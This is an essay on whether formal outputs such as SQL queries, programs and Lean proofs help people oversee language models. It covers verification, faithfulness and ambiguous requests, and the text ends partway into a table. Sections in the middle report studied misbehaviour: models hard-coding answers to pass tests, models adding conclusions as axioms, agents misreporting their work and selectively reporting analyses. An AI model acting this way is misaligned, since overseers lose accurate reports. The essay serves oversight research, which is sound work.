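# Do formal intermediate outputs make language models easier to oversee?

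## What a formal intermediate output is, and the case for requiring one

A formal intermediate output is a program, database query or logical formula that a language model writes and a machine then executes or checks. The best-studied example is text-to-SQL, in which the model translates an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A database then runs the query and returns a number or a table. The model could have answered the question directly, but writing SQL first produces a short text in an exact language, which a person can inspect before or after the database runs it.

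Database researchers mostly want this to work so that people who don't know SQL can get at their data. It also bears on how people supervise AI systems, since running a query is a very small example of an AI system acting through code. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built APEL, a tool that lets people who cannot program pick out the right query from its output on small examples. They hope that such labelling will make it cheaper to supervise AI systems that "take complicated actions by generating and executing code".

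### From a request to an answer

Take a database with two tables. The table `singer` has one row per singer:

| id | name | age | annual_fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | Ben | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | Cleo | 25 | 80 |

The table `performance` has one row for each appearance of a singer in a concert:

| singer_id | concert_id |
|---|---|
| 1 | c1 |
| 1 | c2 |
| 2 | c1 |

The numbers under `singer_id` refer to the `id` column of `singer`, so Ana sang in both concerts, Ben in one and Cleo in none.

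Someone now asks which singers have performed, and in how many concerts each. The model receives this request together with the schema, which describes the tables, their columns and the links between them. Models do much worse without this information. In *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on Spider, a collection of test questions about 200 databases. Codex got 8.3% right when given only the question, and 67% when also given the schema and three sample rows from each table. An answer counted as right if the model's query returned the same result as a reference query written by an expert. Researchers call the share of right answers execution accuracy.

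Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write the model's part of the job as

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

where *q* is the question, *S* the schema and *Q̂* the query that the model puts out, namely the one it rates most probable. Correctness is a further requirement: running *Q̂* has to give the answer that the question implies. Nothing in the maximisation guarantees that.

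A few words of SQL are enough to follow what comes out. The simplest queries look like this:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM singer
WHERE age < 30;
```

`FROM` gives the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows that meet a condition, and `SELECT` gives the columns to return. The result is Ben and Cleo. The request about concerts needs both tables, and a correct query for it is

```sql
SELECT singer.name, COUNT(*)
FROM singer
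JOIN performance ON singer.id = performance.singer_id
GROUP BY singer.id, singer.name;
```

`JOIN` pairs each row of `singer` with every row of `performance` that satisfies the condition after `ON`. The three resulting pairs are Ana with c1, Ana with c2, and Ben with c1. `GROUP BY` groups the pairs by singer, and `COUNT(*)` counts the rows in each group. Grouping by `id` as well as `name` keeps two singers with the same name apart.

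| name | COUNT(*) |
|---|---|
| Ana | 2 |
| Ben | 1 |

Cleo has no row in `performance`, so the join leaves Cleo out. That is right, since the request was for singers who have performed.

The database does the pairing and counting in the last step, without the model. Products differ in what happens between the model writing a query and the database running it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) studies a commercial system in which a validator rejects queries that will not run against the schema. The remaining queries appear in an editable box, and the database runs them only when the user presses Run.

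### A short history

The arrangement is much older than language models. *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) dates one early system, BASEBALL, to 1961. The best known of its successors, LUNAR, answered questions about chemical analyses of moon rocks. Programmers wrote the translation rules by hand, often for a single database, and the rules could misread simple requests. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes a system that was asked for "titles of employees in los angeles" and listed the state where each employee worked, because a rule had matched "in" to the postal code of Indiana. In 1985 the firm Ovum forecast that such interfaces would be a standard option by 1987, but they were not. Researchers turned to semantic parsing, in which a statistical model learns from examples how to translate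 sentences into logical formulas, and in the 2010s neural networks became the main method of translation. General language models followed. Codex reached its 67% without any specific training on text-to-SQL, about level with a purpose-built system that had led the field in December 2020. On BIRD, a harder benchmark with 12,751 questions on 95 real-world databases, the best published score that Dave and colleagues found was 81.67%.

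Semantic parsing also left behind a useful way of describing the arrangement in general. In the notation of Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, an utterance *x* in a context *c* maps to a logical form *z*, and executing *z* in that context gives the action:

$$y = [\![z]\!]_c$$

For "What is the largest prime less than 10?" the logical form is max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)) and the action is to answer 7. For "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" the logical form is a call to a calendar program and the action is to cancel the meetings. Liang distinguishes understanding a sentence from knowing the facts, since one can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. This distinction also helps an overseer, who can check the query about concerts by comparing the question with what the query computes, without knowing how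 often Ana has sung. When the action changes something, as with the meetings, the overseer can check the logical form before any damage is done.

### Leverage

An overseer is the person or system responsible for catching and correcting a model's mistakes. It is often the person who asked the question, but it can also be software. For example, *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, which are programs that take a request, a schema and a candidate query and accept or reject the query. In both cases the standard is the intent, meaning what the person asking wants to know or have done, which the request may express incompletely.

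Leverage is how many more wrong actions an overseer stops or corrects, for the same effort, than the same overseer would with only the final answer to look at. If *C*(*e*) is the number of mistakes caught with effort *e*, then

$$L(e) = C_{\text{formal}}(e) - C_{\text{answer}}(e)$$

In an invented example, an analyst has one hour to check a hundred answers, twenty of which are wrong. The analyst catches four mistakes by reading only the answers and nine by reading the queries as well, so the leverage is five extra mistakes caught. If catching nine took three hours, the fair comparison would be with the number caught in three hours from the answers alone.

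The subtraction matters because a competent person can sometimes spot a wrong answer without seeing the query. A manager of three singers will not believe a report that Ana gave forty concerts last week, and could compare the total with last month's in the time it takes to read the SQL. Leverage can therefore be zero, or even negative if a professional-looking query persuades someone to accept a figure they would otherwise have questioned.

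Research on AI systems that explain their advice suggests that last possibility is plausible. The explanations in that research include highlighted words and lists of the factors that weighed most in a prediction. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that in the experiments where person and machine were about equally good at the task, adding explanations did not improve decisions beyond what people managed with the prediction alone, which is also the baseline for leverage.

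Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. Their clearest example is a machine that reports that a maze has a path to the exit. Someone told only "yes" must solve the maze or trust the machine, but someone shown the path can check it by tracing it. If the path runs through a wall, that person learns that this path is bad, but not whether another exists. Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from the literature by whether the explanation made the answer checkable. In all five where it did, person and machine together did better than either alone. The other 24 included no clear case of this; three looked like successes, but people had done as well on those tasks with just the machine's recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves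 after the results were published, so the clean split deserves some caution. Their standard is also stricter than leverage, which requires only an improvement over having the answer alone.

A query can work like the path in the maze. Suppose the request is "How many singers are under 30?" and the model writes

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer WHERE age <= 30;
```

The database returns 3, but the right number is 2, because Ana is exactly 30. An overseer who sees only the 3 has to know the singers' ages to catch the error, while one who sees the query can catch it by noticing an equals sign. The comparison with the maze holds only partly, because a legal path proves that the exit is reachable, while a query shows only what the database computed. Somebody still has to compare that with what the person wanted.

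### The argument

The case for requiring formal outputs rests on five premises:

1. The program fixes what is done.
2. There is a definite intent to compare it with.
3. Departures from the intent show up.
4. An overseer can tell what the program does.
5. Checking is affordable at the volume produced.

If all five conditions hold, an overseer who has the queries has a workable way to catch mistakes that can't be seen from the answers alone. Each condition can also hold partially, and the queries help less as any condition weakens.

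A SQL query differs from a model's explanation of its own work because the database executes the query's text, so the query determines what is done. A chatbot can explain in English how it reached a figure, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the figure. If the database ran something other than the query, an overseer could approve a faultless query and learn nothing about the action.

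A definite intent is necessary because a query can be wrong only relative to what the person wanted. In the small database, for example, the youngest singers are Ben and Cleo, both 25. If the person asks for the youngest singer, a query that returns just one of them is a mistake if they wanted everyone of the lowest age, and acceptable if either would do. If the person never thought about ties, the overseer has no intent to check the query against.

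Then the mistake has to leave some trace, in an error message, an odd-looking result or a visible mismatch between query and request. A misspelt column name makes the database report an error, but other mistakes produce valid queries. Liang's toy grammar for the question about primes includes a nonsense rule that translates "largest" as *min*, and the resulting formula is valid and evaluates to 2. A query that runs without any error message but does not express the intent is a silent mistranslation. Androutsopoulos and colleagues warned in 1995 that users might not notice when a system had answered a different question, and described one program, TQA, that turned its SQL back into English for the user to confirm. More recently, OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* mentions faulty joins, misapplied filters and unhandled empty values as errors that can "silently invalidate results". Alrashed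 and colleagues note that the data from a wrong query often look plausible enough for people to act on.

A trace in the query helps only an overseer who can read it. In *SEQUEL*, the 1974 IBM paper that introduced SQL under its first name, Chamberlin and Boyce wanted programs to be readable. They hoped the language would be used by people such as accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners who were willing to learn it. For people who were not willing to learn a query language, they thought natural language or menus would be better. Text-to-SQL lets this second group ask questions in natural language, but if the person asking is also the overseer, they have to check the SQL. These users gain the most from the translation and are the least equipped to inspect it.

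Finally, someone has to check the model's output every day. Databricks' *Genie Code features and capabilities*, the documentation for a commercial coding assistant, recommends that users always review generated code before running it. Ipeirotis and Zheng call this work the verification burden, and observe that it lets users find the model's errors without making them any rarer. Better models do not obviously lighten the burden either. At the 81.67% score on BIRD, and taking the benchmark's reference queries as correct, an overseer who reads everything reads five or six queries for each wrong one. At 99%, it would be a hundred. Fewer mistakes get through, but each takes more reading to find, and it is hard to stay attentive when almost everything is fine. The overseer can read only the suspicious queries if mistakes usually leave visible signs, but if most are silent, there is no way to tell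 which queries to skip.

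## What the program fixes, and what a machine can settle about it

The case for formal outputs starts from the premise that the program determines what is done. But when a model is asked to think step by step in English, nothing forces its answer to follow from its working. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school problem about a boy who sells Lego sets to buy video games. The model worked out that he must have had $200 in total, then answered that he had 0 sets left, a number that doesn't appear in the working. The correct answer is 2.

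A reader can at least see that mismatch. Often, though, the working reads well but leaves out what swayed the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. When the cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Even at 59%, someone reading the reasoning would miss the real cause in about two out of five such cases.

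### Faithfulness by construction

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Lyu and colleagues proposed to guarantee this by splitting the work in two. A language model translates the question into a program with comments in English, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. In one of their examples, Rob takes two hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. Without its comments, the model's program is

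```python
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
answer = minutes_royce
```

The interpreter returns the correct answer, 280 minutes. With ordinary written reasoning, the model mixed hours with minutes and answered 120. The program is faithful by construction because the interpreter produces the answer by running it.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Codex got 72.3% right when the interpreter ran its programs and 63.3% with ordinary written reasoning. When the researchers removed the interpreter and had the model state the result of its own program, accuracy fell by 50.8 points.

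The guarantee covers only the running of the program. Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage "still opaque". *Logic-LM* (2023), which similarly passes logic problems to a solver, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Asked whether an apple would sink in water, Lyu's system wrote a program that compares two densities, 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water. The interpreter compared them correctly, but both numbers came from the model's memory, and the interpreter would have run the same comparison if they had been wrong.

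A program can therefore reach a right answer from wrong facts. Lyu and colleagues had crowdworkers check the reasoning behind correct answers. They approved more than 90% of it for arithmetic, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

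### Programs that only print an answer

Suppose someone asks how many concerts took place last year, and the model writes

```sql
SELECT 16;
```

The database returns 16. This query is perfectly faithful in the sense above, because running it produced the answer. But the number came from somewhere inside the model, and an overseer learns almost nothing from the query beyond the answer, except that the database read no table. Software can easily reject every query that reads no table.

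A less obvious version gets past such a rule. Asked how many singers have performed, the model might write

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer WHERE id IN (1, 2);
```

This query reads a real table and returns 2, the right number for the small database of Ana, Ben and Cleo. But the model picked out the two singers itself, so the query will still return 2 if Cleo gives a concert tomorrow.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma3-4B, that researchers rewarded for writing code that passed a set of visible tests. Many of its solutions passed those tests but failed hidden ones because the code looked up the expected answers in a table. After standard training, the model's accompanying reasoning often contained only generic remarks about debugging, but a reader could find the lookup table in the code. In this case, the formal output gave an overseer more information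 than the model's reasoning did.

The program helps oversight only if the answer comes from it. *CodeV* (2025), a paper on models that write code to examine images, describes "decorative" tool use, in which the model runs code but takes its answer from elsewhere. A text-to-SQL product can rule this out by displaying the database's result directly, but an agent that runs a query and then writes its own reply can't.

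Proofs have a close equivalent of `SELECT 16`. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into axioms in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then prove or refute the conclusion. A model could cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof.

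When the models wrote axioms and proof in one go, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating, even with prompts designed to encourage it. When free to choose an answer, the models were right in 94–98% of the cases where they committed to true or false. The researchers then had the model write the axioms first and prove the conclusion in a second step, without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions the researchers classified, 59 were the conclusion itself. Comparing the text from the two steps was enough to catch the additions.

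DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the axioms at the second stage, because its mistakes were already in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion depends on the additional fact that those Games were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, so there was nothing left to prove. Lean accepted the proof, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change.

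### A correct query with a wrong summary

Many systems show the user a sentence summarizing the query result instead of the result itself, and running the query does not ensure that the sentence is accurate. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), which tests an agent on Chicago's crime database, therefore treats the summary as a separate source of error. The model that wrote the summaries saw only the first ten rows of each result, so it summarized longer results without seeing the remaining rows.

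Financial agents often report the right number but misidentify what it refers to. In *NumTrace* (2026), at least 91.6% of the agents' claims passed a check of the value on every type of company filing tested. On 13F filings, in which large investment managers list their holdings, only 65.4–82.7% passed a check of what the value referred to.

Coding agents make similar errors when they report on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 339 problematic claims from such reports. In 45 of them, the agent misreported something it had observed, such as by saying "All clean" when the record showed only that a check had run. In another 56, the agent treated a real edit or intermediate check as proof that a feature worked. These counts don't measure how often agents' reports are false.

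Pressure to reach a particular conclusion can also change the summary alone. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. One agent's regression results hardly changed, but its written verdicts did. In one run it wrote that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then used a looser rule than its own plan required.

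Showing the query and its raw result next to the prose solves much of this problem, if the overseer looks at them.

### Many queries and one report

An agent can also run dozens of analyses and report only one. The reported program did produce the reported number, so an overseer who checks it may find nothing wrong.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied this with agents that each fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and selected one to report. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and asked them all to analyse the data rigorously. The two sides tended to reach opposite conclusions. They still differed when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare. Another AI system checked 160 reports for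 major errors of method and passed 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at 40 reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of these. Each analysis cost about $1.68.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested four frontier agents on data in which every true effect was zero. A standard test on such data should give a "significant" result 5% of the time. When asked for one compelling finding, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

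Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by running the agent again on many subsamples of the data. They record how often it chooses the same analysis overall, and how often it does so on subsamples where that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally. The ratio is

$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks } q \mid p_q \le p)}{\Pr(\text{agent picks } q)}$$

where *q* is the reported analysis, *p* its original p-value and *p_q* its p-value on a new sample. If there is no effect, a p-value for an analysis fixed in advance falls at or below *p* with probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, once the agent has picked *q*, that probability becomes *λp*. With a λ of 2, a reported 0.03 is really worth 0.06. The correction works because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can be reset and made to start afresh, though every rerun costs money.

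A complete log takes less work to produce. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that AI-assisted analysis leaves no record of discarded attempts unless the analyst sets one up. A database can log every query an agent sends, so an overseer could at least see, for example, that the reported query was the fortieth.

The overseer still could not tell from the log why the agent preferred the fortieth query. The agent can explain its choice in words, but then the overseer is again reading a model's account of itself. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes testing whether a model's answer depends only on its written draft and agrees with the draft's conclusion. A query's result automatically passes this kind of test, since it depends only on the query and the data, but it is still uncertain whether the query followed from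 the model's draft. An overseer can judge a single query against a request without knowing whether it did, but needs to know when the agent had many defensible queries to choose from. Nearly all the evidence here concerns honest mistakes and shortcuts. A model deliberately deceiving its overseer could choose queries that would pass the checks it expected.

### What a machine can decide without knowing the intent

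Because a query is in an exact language, software can settle several questions about it before it runs.

| Question | How software settles it |
|---|---|
| Is it valid SQL? | A parser tries to work out its grammatical structure |
| Do the columns exist, and do their types fit? | The database looks up each name in the schema |
| Which tables does it use? | A program collects the table names from the parsed query |
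| Can it change data? | The database runs it under an account that can only read |
| May this person see these data? | The database compares the query with the account's permissions |

For the fourth question, restricting the account is safer than checking that the query starts with `SELECT`, because in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that writes data.

These checks don't depend on what the person wanted, and they can stop serious harm. A model with read-only access can't delete the `singer` table, whatever query it writes. But the previous section's query, which used `age <= 30` to count singers under 30, passes all five checks and returns the wrong number.

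The Chicago crime agent's validation loop sent failed queries back to the model for correction, and it repaired all 160 that failed on the first attempt. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* reports that four to six questions per run still got a wrong result in every configuration, mostly because the agent had read an ambiguous question differently or used the wrong logic. The loop couldn't correct those errors because the queries ran without failing.

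### Deciding whether two queries are equivalent

Software can sometimes also decide whether two queries are equivalent, meaning they return the same rows on every possible database. How hard this is depends on what the queries may contain.

The simplest useful class is the conjunctive queries, which join tables and require certain values to be equal, without "or", "not" or counting. Here are two of them, in a shorthand that leaves out unused columns:

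$$A(n) \leftarrow \text{singer}(s, n),\ \text{performance}(s, c)$$

$$B(n) \leftarrow \text{singer}(s, n),\ \text{performance}(s, c),\ \text{performance}(s, d)$$

*A* returns the name *n* of any singer *s* who performed in some concert *c*. *B* requires a concert *c* and a concert *d* but doesn't require them to be different, so Ben's single concert can serve as both, even though *B* seems to require two appearances.

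Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that one can always settle such cases by looking for a mapping between the variables. Replace *d* in *B* by *c*, and every condition of *B* becomes a condition of *A*. So every answer to *A* is also an answer to *B*. Mapping *A*'s variables to the same letters in *B* shows the converse, and the two queries are equivalent. (This ignores repeated rows. Plain SQL keeps them, and would list Ana twice for *A* and four times for *B*.)

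Chandra and Merlin also proved the problem NP-complete. Checking a proposed mapping is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. With 20 variables in each query, there are 20²⁰ possible mappings, about 10²⁶. Most queries people write are short enough that this doesn't matter much.

For full relational queries, which allow "not", no algorithm can decide in every case whether two queries are equivalent. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every formula of first-order logic, whether some finite database satisfies it. One can turn any such formula into a query that returns a row exactly when the formula is true. That query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing if and only if no finite database satisfies the formula, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether such a database exists.

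Software can still determine whether many particular pairs of queries are equivalent. Two queries differ if they give different results on even one database, and a search through ever larger databases will eventually find such a database if one exists. If the queries are equivalent, the search never ends. Alrashed and colleagues say that because of this difficulty, benchmarks instead use execution accuracy, which compares results on one database.

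Even a perfect equivalence test would not help an overseer much, because it compares two queries, and the overseer has only one query and an English sentence.

### Why a proof can be easier to check than a query

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked it and certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could read it all with care. Nobody needs to, because the claim that it proves fits on one line:

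$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \ \Rightarrow \ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A reader has to check that the Lean version of this line expresses the hypothesis, that the definitions it uses (of the zeta function ζ, for example) are the usual ones, and that the proof adds no axioms of its own. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of the proof, so a longer proof doesn't give the reader more to check.

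An SQL query has no short statement of this kind. For the question about singers under 30, a formal statement of what the query should compute would be the number of rows in `singer` with `age < 30`, which only restates the query. Every condition in a query can change the answer, so the reader has to check the whole query, and longer queries take longer to check.

Lean's advantage also shrinks when a model writes the definitions. The formal statement of a famous conjecture takes its definitions from a library that many mathematicians use and have examined. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the models wrote new predicates and axioms for each problem, and an overseer would have had to compare each one with the English.

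### Moving the translation to the requirements

One could write down the requirements separately and have a machine check the action against them. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents, with a language model writing the formal requirements.

FormalJudge breaks the user's instructions into small questions about the record of what the agent did. Ordinary software handles the questions whose answers it can read directly from the data, such as prices and dates, and a language model answers the rest. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, determines whether the answers satisfy all the requirements.

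In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so Z3 rejects the plan.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with having a language model judge the record directly, and with letting that model write Python scripts to help it judge. The same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, did the judging in each case. Averaged over seven agents, the accuracy was:

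| Benchmark | What it tests | Model alone | Model with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | users' requirements in travel and delivery tasks | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | invented results after a tool fails | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

On Deceivers, even a judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate when judging agents ten times its size. It only had to answer short questions, such as whether a tool had returned an error, and the solver handled the logic.

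Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. The reference verdicts came largely from language models. For VitaBench, the appendix names Claude 4.5 Opus, which also did the judging, so accuracy there partly measures the model's agreement with itself. For Deceivers, the labels came from the experiment's design. The researchers broke the agents' tools and expected deception wherever an agent gave a substantial answer without mentioning the failure. One of FormalJudge's rules for that benchmark expresses nearly the same condition in logic, that a tool failed, the output is substantial, and the agent disclosed no problem. The largest gain is therefore on the task where people had already stated the requirement precisely.

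Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the translation problem remains. They trace most of the remaining errors to the model's mistakes in breaking down the user's intent and in extracting facts from the record. Even the Paris example contains such a mistake. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only that check-in be no earlier than arrival. A hotel booked from 18 March would satisfy this rule, even though it would leave the traveller without a hotel for the first two nights.

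The same problem occurs in legal reasoning. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation into logic as the main bottleneck when models pass questions about contracts to a solver. The models left out assumptions necessary for the argument, or added ones that the contract didn't support.

FormalJudge makes the translation easier to review because a person can read one short rule at a time. After one careful review, a rule about budgets or access to salary records can apply to thousands of actions, whereas someone asking a database a new question has no such rule to reuse.

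## When one request fits several queries

Someone with a new question has only the question to check the query against, and it may fit more than one query. Take the small database of Ana, Ben and Cleo and the request "Which concerts did every singer play?" The person may want the concerts that all the singers have in common:

```sql
SELECT concert_id
FROM performance
GROUP BY concert_id
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT singer_id) = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer);
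```

`HAVING` keeps the groups that meet a condition, in this case the concerts with as many different singers as there are rows in `singer`. Two singers performed in c1 and one in c2, but the database lists three singers, so the result is empty. Or the person may want a list of each singer's concerts:

```sql
SELECT singer.name, performance.concert_id
FROM singer
JOIN performance ON singer.id = performance.singer_id;
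```

This returns three rows: Ana with c1, Ana with c2, and Ben with c1. In a third reading, "every singer" means everyone who has performed at all, so the query leaves out Cleo and returns c1. An overseer who has only the sentence can't say that any of these queries is a mistake.

### A definition, and a problem with it

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, built a benchmark of ambiguous questions and gave a formal definition. Take a database *D* and a set of queries that all produce different results on *D*, ignoring differences of layout. Let *f*(*s*) be those queries in the set that the question *s* could mean. Then

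$$s \text{ is ambiguous} \iff |f(s)| \ge 2$$

The definition doesn't specify which queries a question could mean. People have to judge that, and the benchmark relies on human annotators to do so.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition compares results only on the current contents of one database, so two readings that give the same result now can give different results once the data changes. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a fourth order is pending, with no amount on record. SQL skips missing values when it adds up a column, so the total is $100 with or without pending orders. If someone then fills in $50 for the pending order, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them.

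The AskWise researchers tested how easily this happens on AmbiQT, a benchmark that pairs each question with two reference queries (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*). They took 1,206 questions in which a phrase could refer to either of two columns. Each question's two queries gave the same result on the original data, so none of the questions was ambiguous by the definition above. After the researchers swapped two values in one of the columns, 424 of the pairs (35%) gave different results.

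The swap was artificial, so the 35% doesn't estimate how often real corrections to data would separate two readings. The swap also fails to separate some pairs that other changes would. For example, swapping two values leaves a column's total unchanged, so a query that adds up the whole column returns the same result before and after.

In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately ignore readings that agree on the current data, because choosing between them would not change the answer. That seems right for a one-off question, but it is risky for a query that runs every Monday for a sales report. New data may make the readings disagree, so the person who approved the query in March may be relying on the wrong one by June.

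Some choices also come up so often that treating them as ambiguities would be tiresome. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classes tie handling and number rounding as conventions, which a user could settle once in a preferences menu. Such a convention would decide whether "the youngest singer" in the earlier example should return Ben, Cleo or both.

### Ambiguity in the sentence and in the schema

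The three benchmarks cover different sources of ambiguity. AMBROSIA concentrates on language: the scope of words like "every", whether a phrase applies to one noun or two, and vague terms. AmbiQT concentrates on schemas where several columns or tables fit the same words. ARCS covers both, and includes ambiguity about values and about how to compute something.

| Kind | Request | Possible readings |
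|---|---|---|
| Scope | What activities does each gym offer? | activities common to all gyms; a list for each gym |
| Attachment | Show $150 wellness programs and day spas | both cost $150; only the wellness programs do |
| Vagueness | Who issued CD Special? | the bank; the branch; both |
| Column | What is the capacity of O2 Arena? | seating capacity; standing capacity |
| Table | How many singers do we have? | rows in `performer`; rows in another table whose name fits equally well |
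| Join | What are people's names and addresses? | email addresses, from the main table; postal addresses, from a second table |
| Precomputed aggregate | What is the state's total rice production? | a stored total; a sum over several rows |
| Value | Which transactions were high? | above any of countless thresholds |
| Computation | What was the total sales revenue? | with or without refunded and cancelled orders |

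Whether a request is ambiguous depends on the database as well as the words. "New York" can mean the city or the state, but as Hu and colleagues point out, it is clear enough if the database has only a city column. A database can also make a seemingly clear request ambiguous. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and Zeng, 2025) discusses a question about "Fresno schools" put to a database of California schools with separate columns for city and county. Fresno is both a city and a county, which the user may never have noticed.

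Ding and colleagues add a group of ambiguities that arise when the model has to supply knowledge from outside the database. A question about racing drivers born "after the end of the Vietnam War" could refer to an exact date or to a year, and the schema doesn't indicate which.

To build AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata had a small language model propose pairs of concepts, such as gyms and classes, that could support a given kind of ambiguity. They kept 881 of 1,883 proposals and had the model generate databases around them. Hired annotators then wrote questions and a clear wording of each reading. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions on 846 databases. The researchers kept only readings whose queries returned a result, so "Which concerts did every singer play?" would not have qualified on the small database.

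Bhaskar and colleagues instead started from the Spider benchmark and altered its databases. To create column ambiguity, they asked ChatGPT for two synonyms for a column's name, then replaced the column with two columns named after them. This produced over 3,000 examples with little effort, but Saparina and Lapata object that databases with duplicated information are unrealistic.

ARCS uses six real databases without changing them. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write ambiguous questions and produced 180 for each database. The researchers kept those that seemed realistic and ambiguous, then listed every valid reading and wrote a query for each combination, which took about two and a half hours per question. They drew 311 tasks from 101 questions and designated one reading in each task as the user's.

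So none of the three benchmarks measures how often people's requests are ambiguous. Bhaskar and colleagues cite one estimate that up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database are underspecified, and another that 11% of queries have ambiguous column names. The estimates differ so much partly because they count different things.

### How well models notice

The early results are out of date. In 2023, Bhaskar and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest five queries for each question. Its suggestions included both readings for 37% of table ambiguities, 23% of column ambiguities, 16% of join ambiguities and 9% of ambiguities involving precomputed aggregates. In 2024, the best model on AMBROSIA, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the readings of ambiguous questions, and found every reading for fewer than 2% of those questions. It got about 65% of the clear questions right.

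Scores on both benchmarks have since risen a lot. Yin and colleagues report that IntentRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning on AMBROSIA's training questions, finds 82% of the readings of that benchmark's ambiguous questions. On AmbiQT, which it wasn't trained on, it finds all the readings for about 53% of questions.

ARCS is harder. A model can look through the database and question a simulated user, another language model that has been given the intended reading, before it submits one final query. Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the task separately. In one test, they asked models to list the ambiguities. In the other, they gave models the intended reading and asked only for the SQL.

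| Model | Lists every ambiguity and reading | Correct SQL when told the reading | Correct SQL when it must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
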